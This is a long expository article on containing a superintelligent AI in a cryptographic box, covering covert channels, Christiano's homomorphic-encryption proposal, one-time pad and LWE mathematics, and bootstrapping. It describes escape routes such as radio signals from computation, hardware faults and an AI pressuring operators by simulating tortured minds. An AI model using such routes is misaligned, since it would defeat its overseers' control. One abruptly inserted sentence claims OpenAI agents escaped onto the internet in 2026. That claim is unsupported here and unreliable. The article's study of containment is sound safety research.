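# Information-theoretic and computational guarantees for containing a superintelligent AI

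## Boxed AI and the two kinds of cryptographic guarantee

AI boxing means running an untrusted artificial intelligence inside an environment built to keep it from affecting anything outside. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. Much of the writing on boxing concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task, which might find ways out that its makers had never considered. Its makers would still have to run it to learn what it does, but Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) write in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing whether it is safe to test such a system may itself be unsafe.

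### Why ordinary isolation comes without a proof

The simplest box is a computer with no network connection in a locked room. It probably stops a great deal, but nobody can prove that it stops everything, a problem that predates concern about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can pass information to nobody except the customer who called it. He listed ways a program might leak information. It can encode data in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file that it has permission only to read, while another program reads the bits by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, so that another program on the same machine detects the changes in speed. This last channel is noisy, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

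Lampson thought that a careful designer could list such channels and block each one. But he conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system, and that his examples were only the ones he had been able to think of. Such a list offers little protection against a program cleverer than its author, because the program may find channels the author missed.

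Disconnecting an AI from the network removes some escape routes, but not all of them. Babcock and colleagues note that a program could send radio signals by adjusting the details of its computation, and that developers under pressure create unintended connections. Software can also exploit hardware faults, as in the RowHammer attack, where a program running inside a JavaScript interpreter corrupts memory. Babcock and colleagues recommend layering many imperfect barriers and monitoring for intrusions, which they think could help considerably in practice. This is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't prove that an AI will stay contained. They also describe a separate class of "heavy" methods, which severely hinder an AI's performance or usefulness but may allow theoretical guarantees against particular kinds of failure. In 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents did escape onto the internet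 during a series of cyberattacks.

Inspecting the program beforehand does not solve the problem either. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so a checker might still work on some restricted class. But the theorem partly explains the appeal of an encrypted box, whose guarantee, if it holds, does not depend on predicting what the program will do.

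### The 2010 proposal

The question of what such a guarantee could rest on goes back to Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, and the long argument in its comments. Christiano noted that even an AI with no output channel must run on a computer, which gives off heat and radiation, and that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. To address this, he proposed running the AI in encrypted form, using homomorphic encryption.

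Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but anyone who wants to compute on the data must decrypt it first. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data (ciphertexts) without decrypting it. The output is another ciphertext, and when someone with the key decrypts it, the result is the same as if the machine had worked on the plain data. A fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme allows any computation. Since a program is data to the interpreter that runs it, the encrypted data can include the AI's own code.

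The untrusted AI is the *boxed program*. The *evaluator* is the machine that runs it without holding the key, and the *key holder* is the person or machine able to decrypt the output. A fixed test, the *output gate*, determines whether anything gets decrypted. In Christiano's version, the test also runs under encryption, and the key holder at first decrypts only a single bit, pass or fail. It is hard to do without some opening of this kind. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, judged a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

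Encryption is relevant to heat and radio waves because the evaluator's physical behaviour depends on the ciphertexts it handles. If something outside reacted differently to the encrypted AI than to an encrypted harmless program, that reaction could be used to distinguish the two encryptions. A secure scheme prevents any efficient procedure from doing this, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

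Commenters challenged that proviso. One said that every cipher in history had been broken or eventually would be, and another expected a superintelligence to work out how it was confined and break the code. Christiano replied that he might be wrong about the proof, the physics or the hardness assumption, but that if he was right about them, no amount of intelligence would help the boxed AI. A third commenter noted that unbreakable schemes such as the one-time pad already exist, but that nobody knows whether secure schemes exist without a shared source of randomness. The exchange also included the point that secure homomorphic encryption would imply P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

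Christiano's replies differed on how much hope there was of doing without assumptions. In one he called unconditionally secure schemes "sort of hopelessly optimistic". In another he thought it plausible that someone would find unconditional proofs for this narrow use long before anyone proved P ≠ NP, because the people running the box control the adversary's code. He has since written that the cryptography still looks fine to him but that he no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

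### The one-time pad

The one-time pad encrypts a message of *n* bits with a key of *n* random bits. The sender combines the two bit by bit using XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver XORs the ciphertext with the same key, which recovers the message because any bit XORed with itself gives 0.

If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the ciphertext is 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, and 1101 ⊕ 0110 gives back 1011. An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 can try all sixteen possible keys, but will obtain all sixteen four-bit messages, each exactly once. For example, the key 1101 yields 0000, and the key 0010 yields 1111. Trying every key defeats most ciphers if the attacker has enough time, but here it only produces a list of every message the sender could have written.

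The general proof is hardly longer. Let M be the message, K a key drawn uniformly from the 2ⁿ possible strings and independent of M, and C = M ⊕ K. For any message *m* and ciphertext *c*,

P(C = c | M = m) = P(K = m ⊕ c) = 2⁻ⁿ.

The right-hand side does not contain *m*, so every message gives rise to the same distribution of ciphertexts. That is the definition of *perfect secrecy*. It follows that P(C = c) is 2⁻ⁿ as well, and Bayes' rule then gives

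P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) · 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(M = m).

Seeing the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no reason to change her beliefs about the message, however much computing power she has.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the price of this in 1949. His measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which comes to *n* bits for *n* fair coin tosses. Shannon's theorem is that perfect secrecy requires H(K) ≥ H(M): the key must carry at least as much entropy as the message. The derivation fits on one line,

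H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(M, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(M | K, C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K).

The first equality follows from perfect secrecy. The term H(M | K, C) is zero because the key and the ciphertext together determine the message. The last step holds because extra information never raises entropy on average.

The same conclusion follows from counting. There are only eight three-bit keys, so a given ciphertext can decrypt to at most eight of the sixteen four-bit messages, and an eavesdropper who tries every key can rule out at least the other eight. If a box has a terabyte of memory that could hold any contents, the operators need about eight trillion random key bits to hide those contents perfectly.

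Schneier (2009), in *The History of One-Time Pads and the Origins of SIGABA*, repeats his earlier complaint that the one-time pad doesn't work in practice because it replaces a hard problem of message security with an equally hard problem of key distribution. This objection is weaker for a boxed AI, because the people who encrypt the program and the people who hold the key can work in the same building. But the pad protects the program only while it isn't running, and the evaluator has to run it.

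### Security against unlimited and limited adversaries

Perfect secrecy is brittle as a definition. Suppose an operator discards the all-zero key, because it would send the message out unchanged. The ciphertext 1011 now rules out the message 1011, and perfect secrecy has gone, although very little has leaked. Cryptographers measure how little with *statistical distance*, half the sum of the differences between two probability distributions:

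Δ(X, Y) = ½ Σ |P(X = z) − P(Y = z)|.

The statistical distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is 0.01. A *distinguisher* is any procedure that looks at a sample and answers yes or no, and its *advantage* is the difference between its chances of answering yes on X and on Y. Statistical distance is the largest advantage any distinguisher can reach, even with unlimited computation. For the pad with one key missing, encryptions of two different *n*-bit messages are at distance 1/(2ⁿ − 1), which is one in fifteen for four bits and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128. A scheme is *statistically secure* if this distance stays below some tiny bound for every pair of messages, and perfectly secret if the distance is always zero. Both count as *information-theoretic* or *unconditional* security.

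Allowing a small distance between the ciphertext distributions barely shortens the key. An adversary with unlimited computing power can check whether any key decrypts the ciphertext to a randomly chosen message *m*. If the ciphertext encrypts *m*, some key does. If it encrypts a message fixed before *m* was chosen, the probability that some key decrypts it to *m* is at most the number of keys divided by the number of messages. With a key one bit shorter than the message, that ratio is one half, so the adversary's advantage in distinguishing some pair of messages is at least one half, far more than a small distance would allow.

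Nearly all practical cryptography therefore assumes that the adversary has limited computing power. The designer picks a *security parameter* λ, which sets the key length. In a cipher with λ-bit keys, raising λ from 128 to 129 doubles the work of trying every key. The adversary may run any randomised algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. An advantage is *negligible* if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ, as 2⁻λ does and 1/λ¹⁰ does not. Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no such adversary can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage. A scheme is *computationally secure* if the encryptions of any two messages of equal length are computationally indistinguishable.

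The gap between the two standards is clear in a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose the seed is 256 bits and the output is a million. The generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output is at a statistical distance of at least 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁷⁴⁴ from true randomness. An adversary with unlimited computing power can try every seed and almost always tell the output from a random string, but a bounded adversary can't if the generator is secure. Using the million bits as a pad gives a cipher whose key is nearly four thousand times shorter than its message, far below Shannon's bound. The cipher is safe only while nobody has a fast way to recognise the generator's output.

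No real adversary has unlimited computing power, not even a superintelligence. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to get through 2²⁵⁶ of them. Assuming an unlimited adversary is still useful because a guarantee that holds against one covers every algorithm, including those that nobody has discovered. Computational security doesn't offer this protection. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Discover a New Foundation for Quantum Secrecy* explains that researchers have not managed to prove that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, is truly hard, and that a clever enough algorithm would break all the classical cryptography that relies on such problems. The one-time pad would remain secure. One would expect a superintelligence to have the kind of ideas such an attack requires, and it would not need a larger computer.

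Security can sometimes rest on physics instead of on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. For example, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard devised a protocol that relies on the fact that measuring a quantum system disturbs it. But according to Quanta Magazine, two papers proved in 1997 that the laws of quantum physics alone can never fully secure bit commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope and an ingredient of most advanced protocols.

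### What "unconditional" leaves in place

An "unconditional" proof uses no hardness assumption, but it can still depend on other assumptions. The proof for the one-time pad, for example, assumes that the key is uniformly random, secret and never reused, and that an eavesdropper sees only the ciphertext. Any of these assumptions can be false in practice.

If the sender encrypts a second message, 0001, with the key 0110 from the example, the ciphertext is 0111. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves 1010, which is the XOR of the two messages. A key that isn't uniformly random also leaks information, though less obviously. Suppose each key bit is 1 with probability 0.51, and the message is either ten thousand zeros or ten thousand ones. The ciphertext then contains about 5,100 ones in the first case and 4,900 in the second, and an eavesdropper who counts them will guess the message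 correctly about 98% of the time.

An encrypted box needs the same kind of extra assumptions whether or not its encryption relies on a hard problem. In 2010, one commenter wondered whether an AI that knew the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, could search for messages whose ciphertexts formed a signal readable from outside. Christiano replied that every encryption mixes in fresh secret randomness, so the AI cannot predict its ciphertexts. This holds as long as the randomness stays secret. He also pointed out that in the standard model the evaluator can leak anything, since it handles only ciphertexts, but the computer that encrypts the program is assumed to keep the key perfectly secret. Real computers tend to leak some information about the keys they handle as radiation, so his post considered doing those computations on a quantum computer or destroying the key. Another commenter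 worried that a key holder might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity, and Christiano agreed that this was a real problem.

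## Stating what the box must prevent, and from whom

The operators of a box want to run a program without it changing anything outside. Encryption keeps a message secret, but a program could do a lot of damage without anyone learning its code, so it isn't obvious that a cipher helps. Christiano's argument in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* connects the two goals by treating any effect on the outside world as information about the program.

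### From secrecy to containment

The argument begins by turning the boxed program into data. Terrisse's *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) illustrates this step with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Suitable starting patterns can carry out any computation, so a programmer could in principle write an AI as a starting pattern. The evaluator receives the encrypted grid and applies the rule to every cell a set number of times, performing the same operations in the same order whether the grid contains an AI or random noise.

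An ordinary interpreter takes more care, because programs branch. If the evaluator skipped the branch that the program didn't take, its behaviour would reveal which branch that was. It therefore computes both. If *b* is the encrypted condition and *x* and *y* are the encrypted results of the two branches, it computes

(b AND x) ⊕ ((1 ⊕ b) AND y),

which equals *x* when *b* is 1 and *y* when *b* is 0. For the same reason, the simplest designs touch every memory location whenever the program reads one. The outcome is a fixed circuit, a list of logic gates that the operators can write down before the program starts.

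Some commenters in 2010 doubted that this was possible. One objected that homomorphic encryption hides data but not code, and cited a proof by Barak and colleagues that no general method can scramble a program for someone else to run. Christiano replied that the proof concerns obfuscation, where whoever runs the scrambled program can read its outputs. With homomorphic encryption, they get only encrypted outputs, and the program is encrypted too, as an input to the interpreter. Another commenter suggested that the AI could signal in a kind of Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short computations. The fixed circuit rules this out because the evaluator computes exactly the same gates whether the program is working or has stopped, so, as Christiano remarked, an observer couldn't even tell whether the AI had given up.

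The evaluator learns the size of the encrypted program and the number of steps to run. Terrisse suggests padding the grid and fixing a very high limit on both numbers in advance. The program can store its answer in a part of the grid that survives the surplus steps.

The rest is a short proof by contradiction. Let *p* be the dangerous program and *p₀* a harmless one padded to the same length. Let H be any event outside the box, such as a fire in the building, and write h(p) for the probability that H happens when the evaluator runs an encryption of *p*. Nobody decrypts anything. Now consider this procedure: take a ciphertext that encrypts either *p* or *p₀*, give it to the evaluator, wait for the run to finish, and answer yes if H has happened. The procedure is a distinguisher, and its advantage is |h(p) − h(p₀)|. If the scheme limits every distinguisher to an advantage of at most ε, then

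h(p) ≤ h(p₀) + ε.

No one has to carry out the procedure. If the dangerous program made a fire noticeably more likely, the procedure would break the encryption, so a secure scheme rules out that effect too. Terrisse gives the same argument for perfect secrecy, where ε is zero. If the computers running the code blew up because the code was dangerous, the explosion would reveal something about the code, which perfect secrecy makes impossible.

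The inequality compares two programs, but it doesn't make h(p₀) small. For example, a room full of processors can catch fire whatever they are computing. Terrisse considers harm extremely unlikely because the evaluator only applies a fixed rule to what looks like a random grid. It would be strange for that to be dangerous, but this is a judgement about engineering, and the cryptography provides no evidence for or against it.

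The comparison also assumes that people's beliefs about what is in the box stay the same. The operators know which program they encrypted, and that knowledge can affect them. One commenter on the 2010 post imagined an AI that creates humanlike minds inside the box and tortures them until the operators release it. The operators would expect this without receiving any message, and might wish they had never switched the machine on. The proof doesn't cover this pressure, because they would feel it even if someone had secretly replaced the AI with a program that did nothing. Christiano thought that running the AI in this way was no worse than having its code exist at all, though another commenter felt that running it made the danger more tangible. The proof also doesn't cover the welfare of minds inside the box, since it concerns only events outside.

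### Who has access to what

The argument depends on keeping four parties apart.

| Party | What it has access to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed program | Its own code, memory and inputs, all in plain form | Its ciphertexts, the secret key and the randomness used to encrypt it |
| Evaluator | The ciphertexts, the public material needed to compute on them, the program's padded size and the number of steps | The secret key |
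| Outsider with the ciphertext | At most everything the evaluator has, including its heat, timing and radio emissions | The secret key |
| Key holder | The secret key, and therefore anything it chooses to decrypt | Nothing, so the box relies on its restraint |

The boxed program has no instruction that would read the ciphertexts, so it can't try to break the encryption unless the operators feed them back in as input. It works on its own plain data, just as a Game of Life pattern develops identically whether or not the machine stores its cells in encrypted form. This differs from the contest several commenters pictured, in which a superintelligence tries to break a human-designed code from the inside.

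Suppose the boxed program discovers a fast algorithm for the problem on which the encryption rests. It would have nothing to use the algorithm on unless the operators had also told it the public key. With that key it might work out the secret key, but it still wouldn't know the random numbers that went into its ciphertexts. The discovery would void the proof, because it would show that an efficient attack exists. It might not open the box, however, because something outside would still have to respond to the ciphertexts differently. The operators can remove even this possibility by withholding the public key, which the program doesn't need in order to run.

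Someone outside the box would therefore have to break the encryption. A rival organisation might steal a copy of the ciphertext, or an employee might take one home, and either could use another AI to do the mathematics. Anyone who recovered the program could then run it without a box. The definition of security does cover some conspiracy between the program and the outsider, because it requires the encryptions of *every* two messages of equal length to look alike, even when one message is a program that the outsider wrote to be recognisable.

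The security of a box that relies on a hardness assumption thus depends on the skill of the best codebreaker outside it, which may be an AI. In July, Willison (2026) posted a passage whose writer thought AI could hardly have picked up cryptanalysis at a better time, because cryptographers are already replacing their public-key algorithms with ones based on newer problems. Even if the timing is good for cryptography in the long run, someone judging a box today can't assume that only human mathematicians will study its ciphertexts.

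### Confinement and non-interference

Computer security has a vocabulary for what the box must do. Lampson, whose confinement problem concerned programs that leak their customers' data, observed that confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same is true of an encrypted box. Code is confined when it runs on the evaluator but not when it runs on an ordinary computer, and the operators can confine it without inspecting it.

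Lampson rejected total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, as impractical. For the channels that remained, such as the bill for the service or the load on the machine, he proposed *masking*. The customer, instead of the confined program, determines everything that goes into these channels. The operating system enforces the customer's choice, and may have to slow the program down or generate needless disk accesses to do so. A fixed circuit does something very similar when it uses gates for branches that the program didn't take.

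Lampson's designer had to list the channels before masking them, and could miss some. The secrecy argument for encryption also covers channels that nobody has thought of, as long as they depend only on what the evaluator has. For example, if a processor's temperature varies with the number of ones in the ciphertexts, the operators don't need to know about it. Anyone can count ones, so if the count depended on the program, counting them would already break the encryption.

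Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a formal definition of the requirement, which they called *non-interference*. They modelled a system as a machine with a set of users. Each user can issue commands, which change the machine's state, and each user receives some output. Take a sequence *w* of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user *u* receives after the machine has processed the whole sequence. Let w∖G be the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

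out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer developed the theory of noninterference, says that one domain doesn't interfere with another if no action by the first can influence the outputs that the second subsequently sees. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file doesn't exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting the file don't interfere with some user, the machine will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done.

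To apply this to a box, let G contain only the boxed program and let G′ be everyone outside. Non-interference then means that the outsiders receive exactly what they would have received if the program had never done anything. Goguen and Meseguer listed confinement among the policies their approach can express. They assumed that the output function includes all the information the system gives its users, and noted that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they didn't try to model. A proof of non-interference for a real computer therefore covers heat or radio signals only if the model includes them.

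In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean compared non-interference with several later variants and concluded that handling causes properly requires treating programs as explicit input to the system. An encrypted box receives its program as explicit input, in the form of a ciphertext.

Taken literally, however, the 1982 definition rules out even a perfectly secret box. Under the one-time pad with the key 0110, the program 1011 becomes 1101 and the program 0000 becomes 0110, so an outsider reading the evaluator's memory sees different outputs. Only the probability distribution of the outputs over all possible keys stays the same. For systems that use randomness, the definition therefore has to compare distributions instead of individual outputs. *Probabilistic non-interference* requires the outsiders' observations to have the same distribution whatever the program does, or distributions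 at a tiny statistical distance from each other. The weaker *computational non-interference* requires only that the distributions be computationally indistinguishable. A box with information-theoretic security would meet the first requirement, but one that relies on a hardness assumption is guaranteed to meet only the second.

### Whether the difference matters for physical harm

The conclusion about harm follows directly from perfect secrecy. Let C be everything the evaluator receives, and let R be everything else that affects the outside world, including chance, none of which depends on the program. Whatever happens outside is some function F(C, R). If C has the same distribution for *p* and *p₀*, then so does F(C, R), and h(p) = h(p₀) for every event H. If the two distributions of C are at a statistical distance δ, then h(p) and h(p₀) differ by at most δ, because processing both distributions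 in the same way can't increase the distance between them. This holds for any F, even one that involves unknown physics, a thousand years of waiting, or another superintelligence.

Computational security gives the same conclusion only if F and the test for whether H has happened together form an efficient procedure. It allows large differences that no efficient test can detect. For example, if the pad is stretched from a short seed, the ciphertexts of two programs can have distributions that barely overlap. The boxed program may well change the distribution of states inside the evaluator almost completely, so the operators need to know whether such a change could hurt anyone.

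It is hard to see how physical harm could depend on what the ciphertext contains unless something broke the encryption. For example, a power supply that overheated only when the ciphertext contained a hostile AI would have to break the encryption. The test for H usually takes little computation, since harm such as a burned-down building is easy to detect. If a computer could also efficiently simulate the physical events leading from the ciphertext to the harm, the simulation and the test together would be an efficient distinguisher, which the scheme rules out.

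Christiano claimed a proof that his barriers would look confusing "to any system that can exist in the physical universe". The claim depends on an assumption about physics as well as one about mathematics. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the processes around a data centre, so the hard problem must lie outside BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Christiano accepted that he might be wrong about this.

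The two guarantees do differ when an outsider tries to break the encryption, and they also differ in how long they last. Terrisse points out that a ciphertext under a computational scheme still contains the information about the program, which is merely too hard to extract. An outsider who keeps a copy can wait for a better algorithm or a bigger computer, and could recover a dangerous program long after the operators have switched off the box. Destroying the ciphertexts afterwards helps only if no copies exist. A ciphertext with perfect secrecy remains useless to the outsider however long she keeps it.

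By contrast, the small advantage ε that computational security permits hardly matters. Suppose the operators choose a key length at which no feasible process has an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A billion runs of the box would then add at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ to the probability of disaster. Even with human extinction at stake, this is tiny compared with any sensible estimate of the chance that the hardness assumption is false. In practice, the choice between the two guarantees depends on how likely the assumption is to fail and how much the operators would have to give up to do without it.

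### Proofs about confinement and proofs about goals

Terrisse argued in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) that if a superintelligence could kill everyone, its makers should have an unconditional proof of safety. He thought such proofs were possible for control, which means stopping a superintelligence from achieving bad objectives, but nearly impossible for alignment, which means giving it good objectives.

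In 1973, Lampson similarly distinguished two ways an untrusted program can harm a customer who calls it. The program may leak the customer's data, or it may fail to do what its owner advertised. He saw some hope of preventing leaks by technical means, but he knew of no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program.

Confinement is easier to prove than good goals because the secrecy proof is about the encryption. It holds for every program of a given length, so nobody has to understand the program to use it. A proof about goals would have to be about one particular, very complicated program, and it would need a mathematical statement of what counts as a good goal. One commenter on the 2010 post thought that choosing this statement was the real obstacle, writing that the problem "isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms."

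People disagree about how hopeless this is. In the same discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the proofs he had in mind would preserve programmers' good intentions while an AI modified itself. He said that much stronger techniques would be needed to verify a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence, and he thought it very unlikely that people would have those techniques and still be unable to build a safe AI directly. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But he conceded that stating the goal formally might be as hard as the original problem. Neither of them presented a proof about goals, conditional or otherwise, so Terrisse's contrast fits what they said.

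The secrecy proof doesn't cover everything that Terrisse includes under control. It prevents a superintelligence from achieving bad objectives only while nobody decrypts its output. Once the key holder reads an answer, the safety of that answer depends on the program's objectives or on how well the output gate checks it. Encryption hides a malicious program exactly as well as a helpful one, so any guarantee about behaviour has to come from the check. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) describes cryptographic containment as a way to guarantee a model's behaviour mathematically before decrypting it, which encryption alone can't do.

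Terrisse largely avoids this difficulty by asking very little of the box. He doesn't think that running a superintelligence is ever useful, and he wants the box only so that the world might survive if somebody runs one anyway. He suggests that people would soon notice a hole in the box because the superintelligence would change the world dramatically. This is not much comfort, and in Lampson's experience with ordinary programs, a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike poor performance, which shows in a program's outputs.

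Terrisse guessed that there was around a 95 per cent chance that superintelligences could find a flaw in a box that releases nothing, even if thousands of cryptographers had endorsed a proof of its perfect secrecy. This doesn't contradict his belief in proofs, because he was mostly worried about faulty implementations and physical leaks, which a proof about ciphertexts doesn't cover. He later found a more basic problem with the quantum encryption scheme he planned to use, which was that he could extract information about the program from its ciphertext.

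## Building the box with homomorphic encryption

The argument for containment depends on an encryption scheme that lets a machine without the key compute on ciphertexts for as long as the boxed program runs. In 2009, Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme that could handle any computation. Most of its successors rest on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that each contain a small error. A version of these schemes small enough to check by hand can show how they work and why they are slow.

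### A toy version of LWE encryption

The toy works modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters. The secret key is the number 17. To encrypt a bit *m*, the operators pick a random number *a* from 0 to 100 and a small random error *e*, which may be negative. The ciphertext is the pair

(a, b), with b = 17a + 2e + m (mod 101).

The key holder decrypts by computing b − 17a, which leaves 2e + m. She writes the result as a number between −50 and 50 and checks whether it is odd or even. Because 2e is always even, an odd result means m was 1.

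Suppose the operators encrypt the bit 1 with a = 40 and e = 2. The remainder of 17 × 40 = 680 is 74, so b = 74 + 4 + 1 = 79, and the ciphertext is (40, 79). They then encrypt 1 again with a = 25 and e = −1. The remainder of 17 × 25 = 425 is 21, so b = 21 − 2 + 1 = 20, and the ciphertext is (25, 20), which shows no visible sign of containing the same bit as the first.

The errors protect the key. Without them, the first ciphertext would have been (40, 75), and anyone who knew that it encrypted 1 could have solved 40s = 74 (mod 101) to find s = 17. With errors, each ciphertext gives an attacker an equation that is off by a small unknown amount. When the key consists of many numbers, the attacker has to combine many such equations to solve for them, and the errors add up until they are too large for the attacker to recover the key.

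The toy scheme offers no security. It has only 101 possible keys, so an attacker can try each one and keep those that leave a small remainder for every ciphertext she has seen. In a real scheme, as *TFHE-SBC* (2025) describes it, *a* is a list of random numbers called the mask, and *b* contains the inner product of the mask and the key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The security proof uses the *decision* version of LWE, which *Efficient Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes as the problem of telling pairs made this way from pairs in which *b* is completely random. If no efficient procedure can do that, *b* hides the message from a bounded attacker much as a one-time pad would.

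### Adding, multiplying and running out of room

To add two ciphertexts, the evaluator adds their entries. Adding (40, 79) and (25, 20) gives (65, 99). The key holder computes 17 × 65 = 1105, which has remainder 95, and 99 − 95 = 4. Since 4 is even, the ciphertext encrypts 0, which is 1 ⊕ 1. The evaluator has computed an XOR without knowing the key or either bit.

The quantity 2e + m is the ciphertext's *noise*. The two original ciphertexts had noise 5 and −1, and their sum has noise 4, because adding ciphertexts also adds their noise.

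Multiplication takes more work. If the ciphertexts are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) and the key is *s*, the product of their noises is

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The evaluator doesn't know *s*, but it can compute the three coefficients, here 65, 48 and 91. The key holder then computes 65 − 48 × 17 + 91 × 17², which is −5 modulo 101. Because −5 is odd, the result is 1, the correct value of 1 AND 1. The noise is also −5, the product of 5 and −1, because multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their noise.

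The product has three entries instead of two, and further multiplications would make it longer. Real schemes shrink it back to two using *evaluation keys*, extra ciphertexts that contain information about the secret key, such as an encryption of *s*². The evaluator can also flip a bit (NOT) by adding 1 to *b*. XOR, AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit, including the interpreter that runs the boxed program.

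However, decryption works only while the noise stays between −50 and 50. Suppose the evaluator adds eleven ciphertexts that each encrypt 1 with noise 5. The total noise is 55, which the key holder reads as 55 − 101 = −46. That is even, so she gets 0, although the XOR of eleven ones is 1. Multiplication reaches the limit much sooner. The product of three such ciphertexts has noise 125, which she reads as 125 − 101 = 24. She again gets 0 when the answer should be 1.

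A larger modulus leaves more room for noise, but repeated multiplication uses it up quickly. Repeated squaring takes noise of 5 to 25, then 625, then 390,625, roughly doubling the number of digits each time. A circuit with L multiplications in a row would therefore need a modulus with about 2ᴸ times as many digits.

Later schemes avoid this doubling by scaling the ciphertext down after each multiplication, which shrinks the noise along with the modulus. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. The modulus is a product of many primes, and each multiplication uses up one or more of them, so the number of multiplications remaining is roughly proportional to the number of primes left. Ten more multiplications in a row require a fixed number of extra primes. Without the scaling, they would make the modulus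 a thousand times longer.

Cryptographers call a scheme *levelled* if it can handle circuits only up to a depth that the operators choose in advance.

### Bootstrapping

Decryption removes all the noise, because a plain bit has none. The evaluator doesn't have the key, so it can't decrypt directly. But decryption is a computation, and the evaluator can compute on encrypted data. Gentry's idea, *bootstrapping*, is to give the evaluator an encryption of the secret key so that it can run decryption under encryption.

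In the toy example, the operators would write the secret key *s* = 17 in binary as 0010001 and encrypt each of the seven bits. To refresh a noisy ciphertext (*a*, *b*), the evaluator runs a circuit that computes *b* − *sa*, brings the result into the range from −50 to 50 and checks whether it is odd. The evaluator already knows *a* and *b*, so they enter the circuit unencrypted, while the bits of *s* enter encrypted. Because the evaluator runs the circuit under encryption, the output is a new ciphertext of the message *m*.

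The noise in the new ciphertext comes entirely from running the decryption circuit, however noisy the old ciphertext was, provided that the key holder could still have decrypted it. If the decryption circuit is short enough to leave room for one more gate, the evaluator can alternate between computing a gate and refreshing the result indefinitely. The toy scheme is much too small for this, because decryption takes many multiplications in a row and the scheme can handle only one or two. Gentry's original design could barely do it. He had to publish a hint about the secret key to shorten decryption, which required a further hardness assumption. Later schemes based on LWE don't need the hint.

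Bootstrapping also keeps the final ciphertext small. *Efficient Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* calls this *compactness* and defines it as an output size that doesn't depend on the size of the computation. In practice, compactness leaves the key holder very little work to do at the end. Without this requirement, a scheme would count as homomorphic even if the evaluator just returned the original ciphertexts with a note of which computation to perform, and the key holder decrypted them and performed it herself. That would defeat the purpose of the box, because the key holder would be running the dangerous program unencrypted.

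### Circular security

With bootstrapping, the evaluator holds an encryption of the secret key under that same key. The usual definition of security doesn't cover this case. It requires that an attacker can't distinguish between encryptions of two messages she chose, and she can't choose the secret key because she doesn't know it.

A scheme can meet the usual definition of security and still be unsafe for encrypting its own key. For example, we could modify any secure scheme so that the encryption algorithm outputs the message unencrypted if it is the secret key. An attacker who chooses messages would have to guess the key to exploit this rule, so the modified scheme still meets the definition. But if the operators ever encrypt the key under itself, they reveal it.

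*Circular security* is the assumption that encrypting a scheme's key under itself doesn't make the scheme insecure. Known counterexamples tend to be contrived, and nobody seems to know of an attack on the main LWE schemes that uses the encrypted key. But nobody has derived circular security from the hardness of LWE. *Post-Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), which compares several families of FHE schemes, still lists it as an assumption, and work in 2026 doesn't appear to have removed the need for it.

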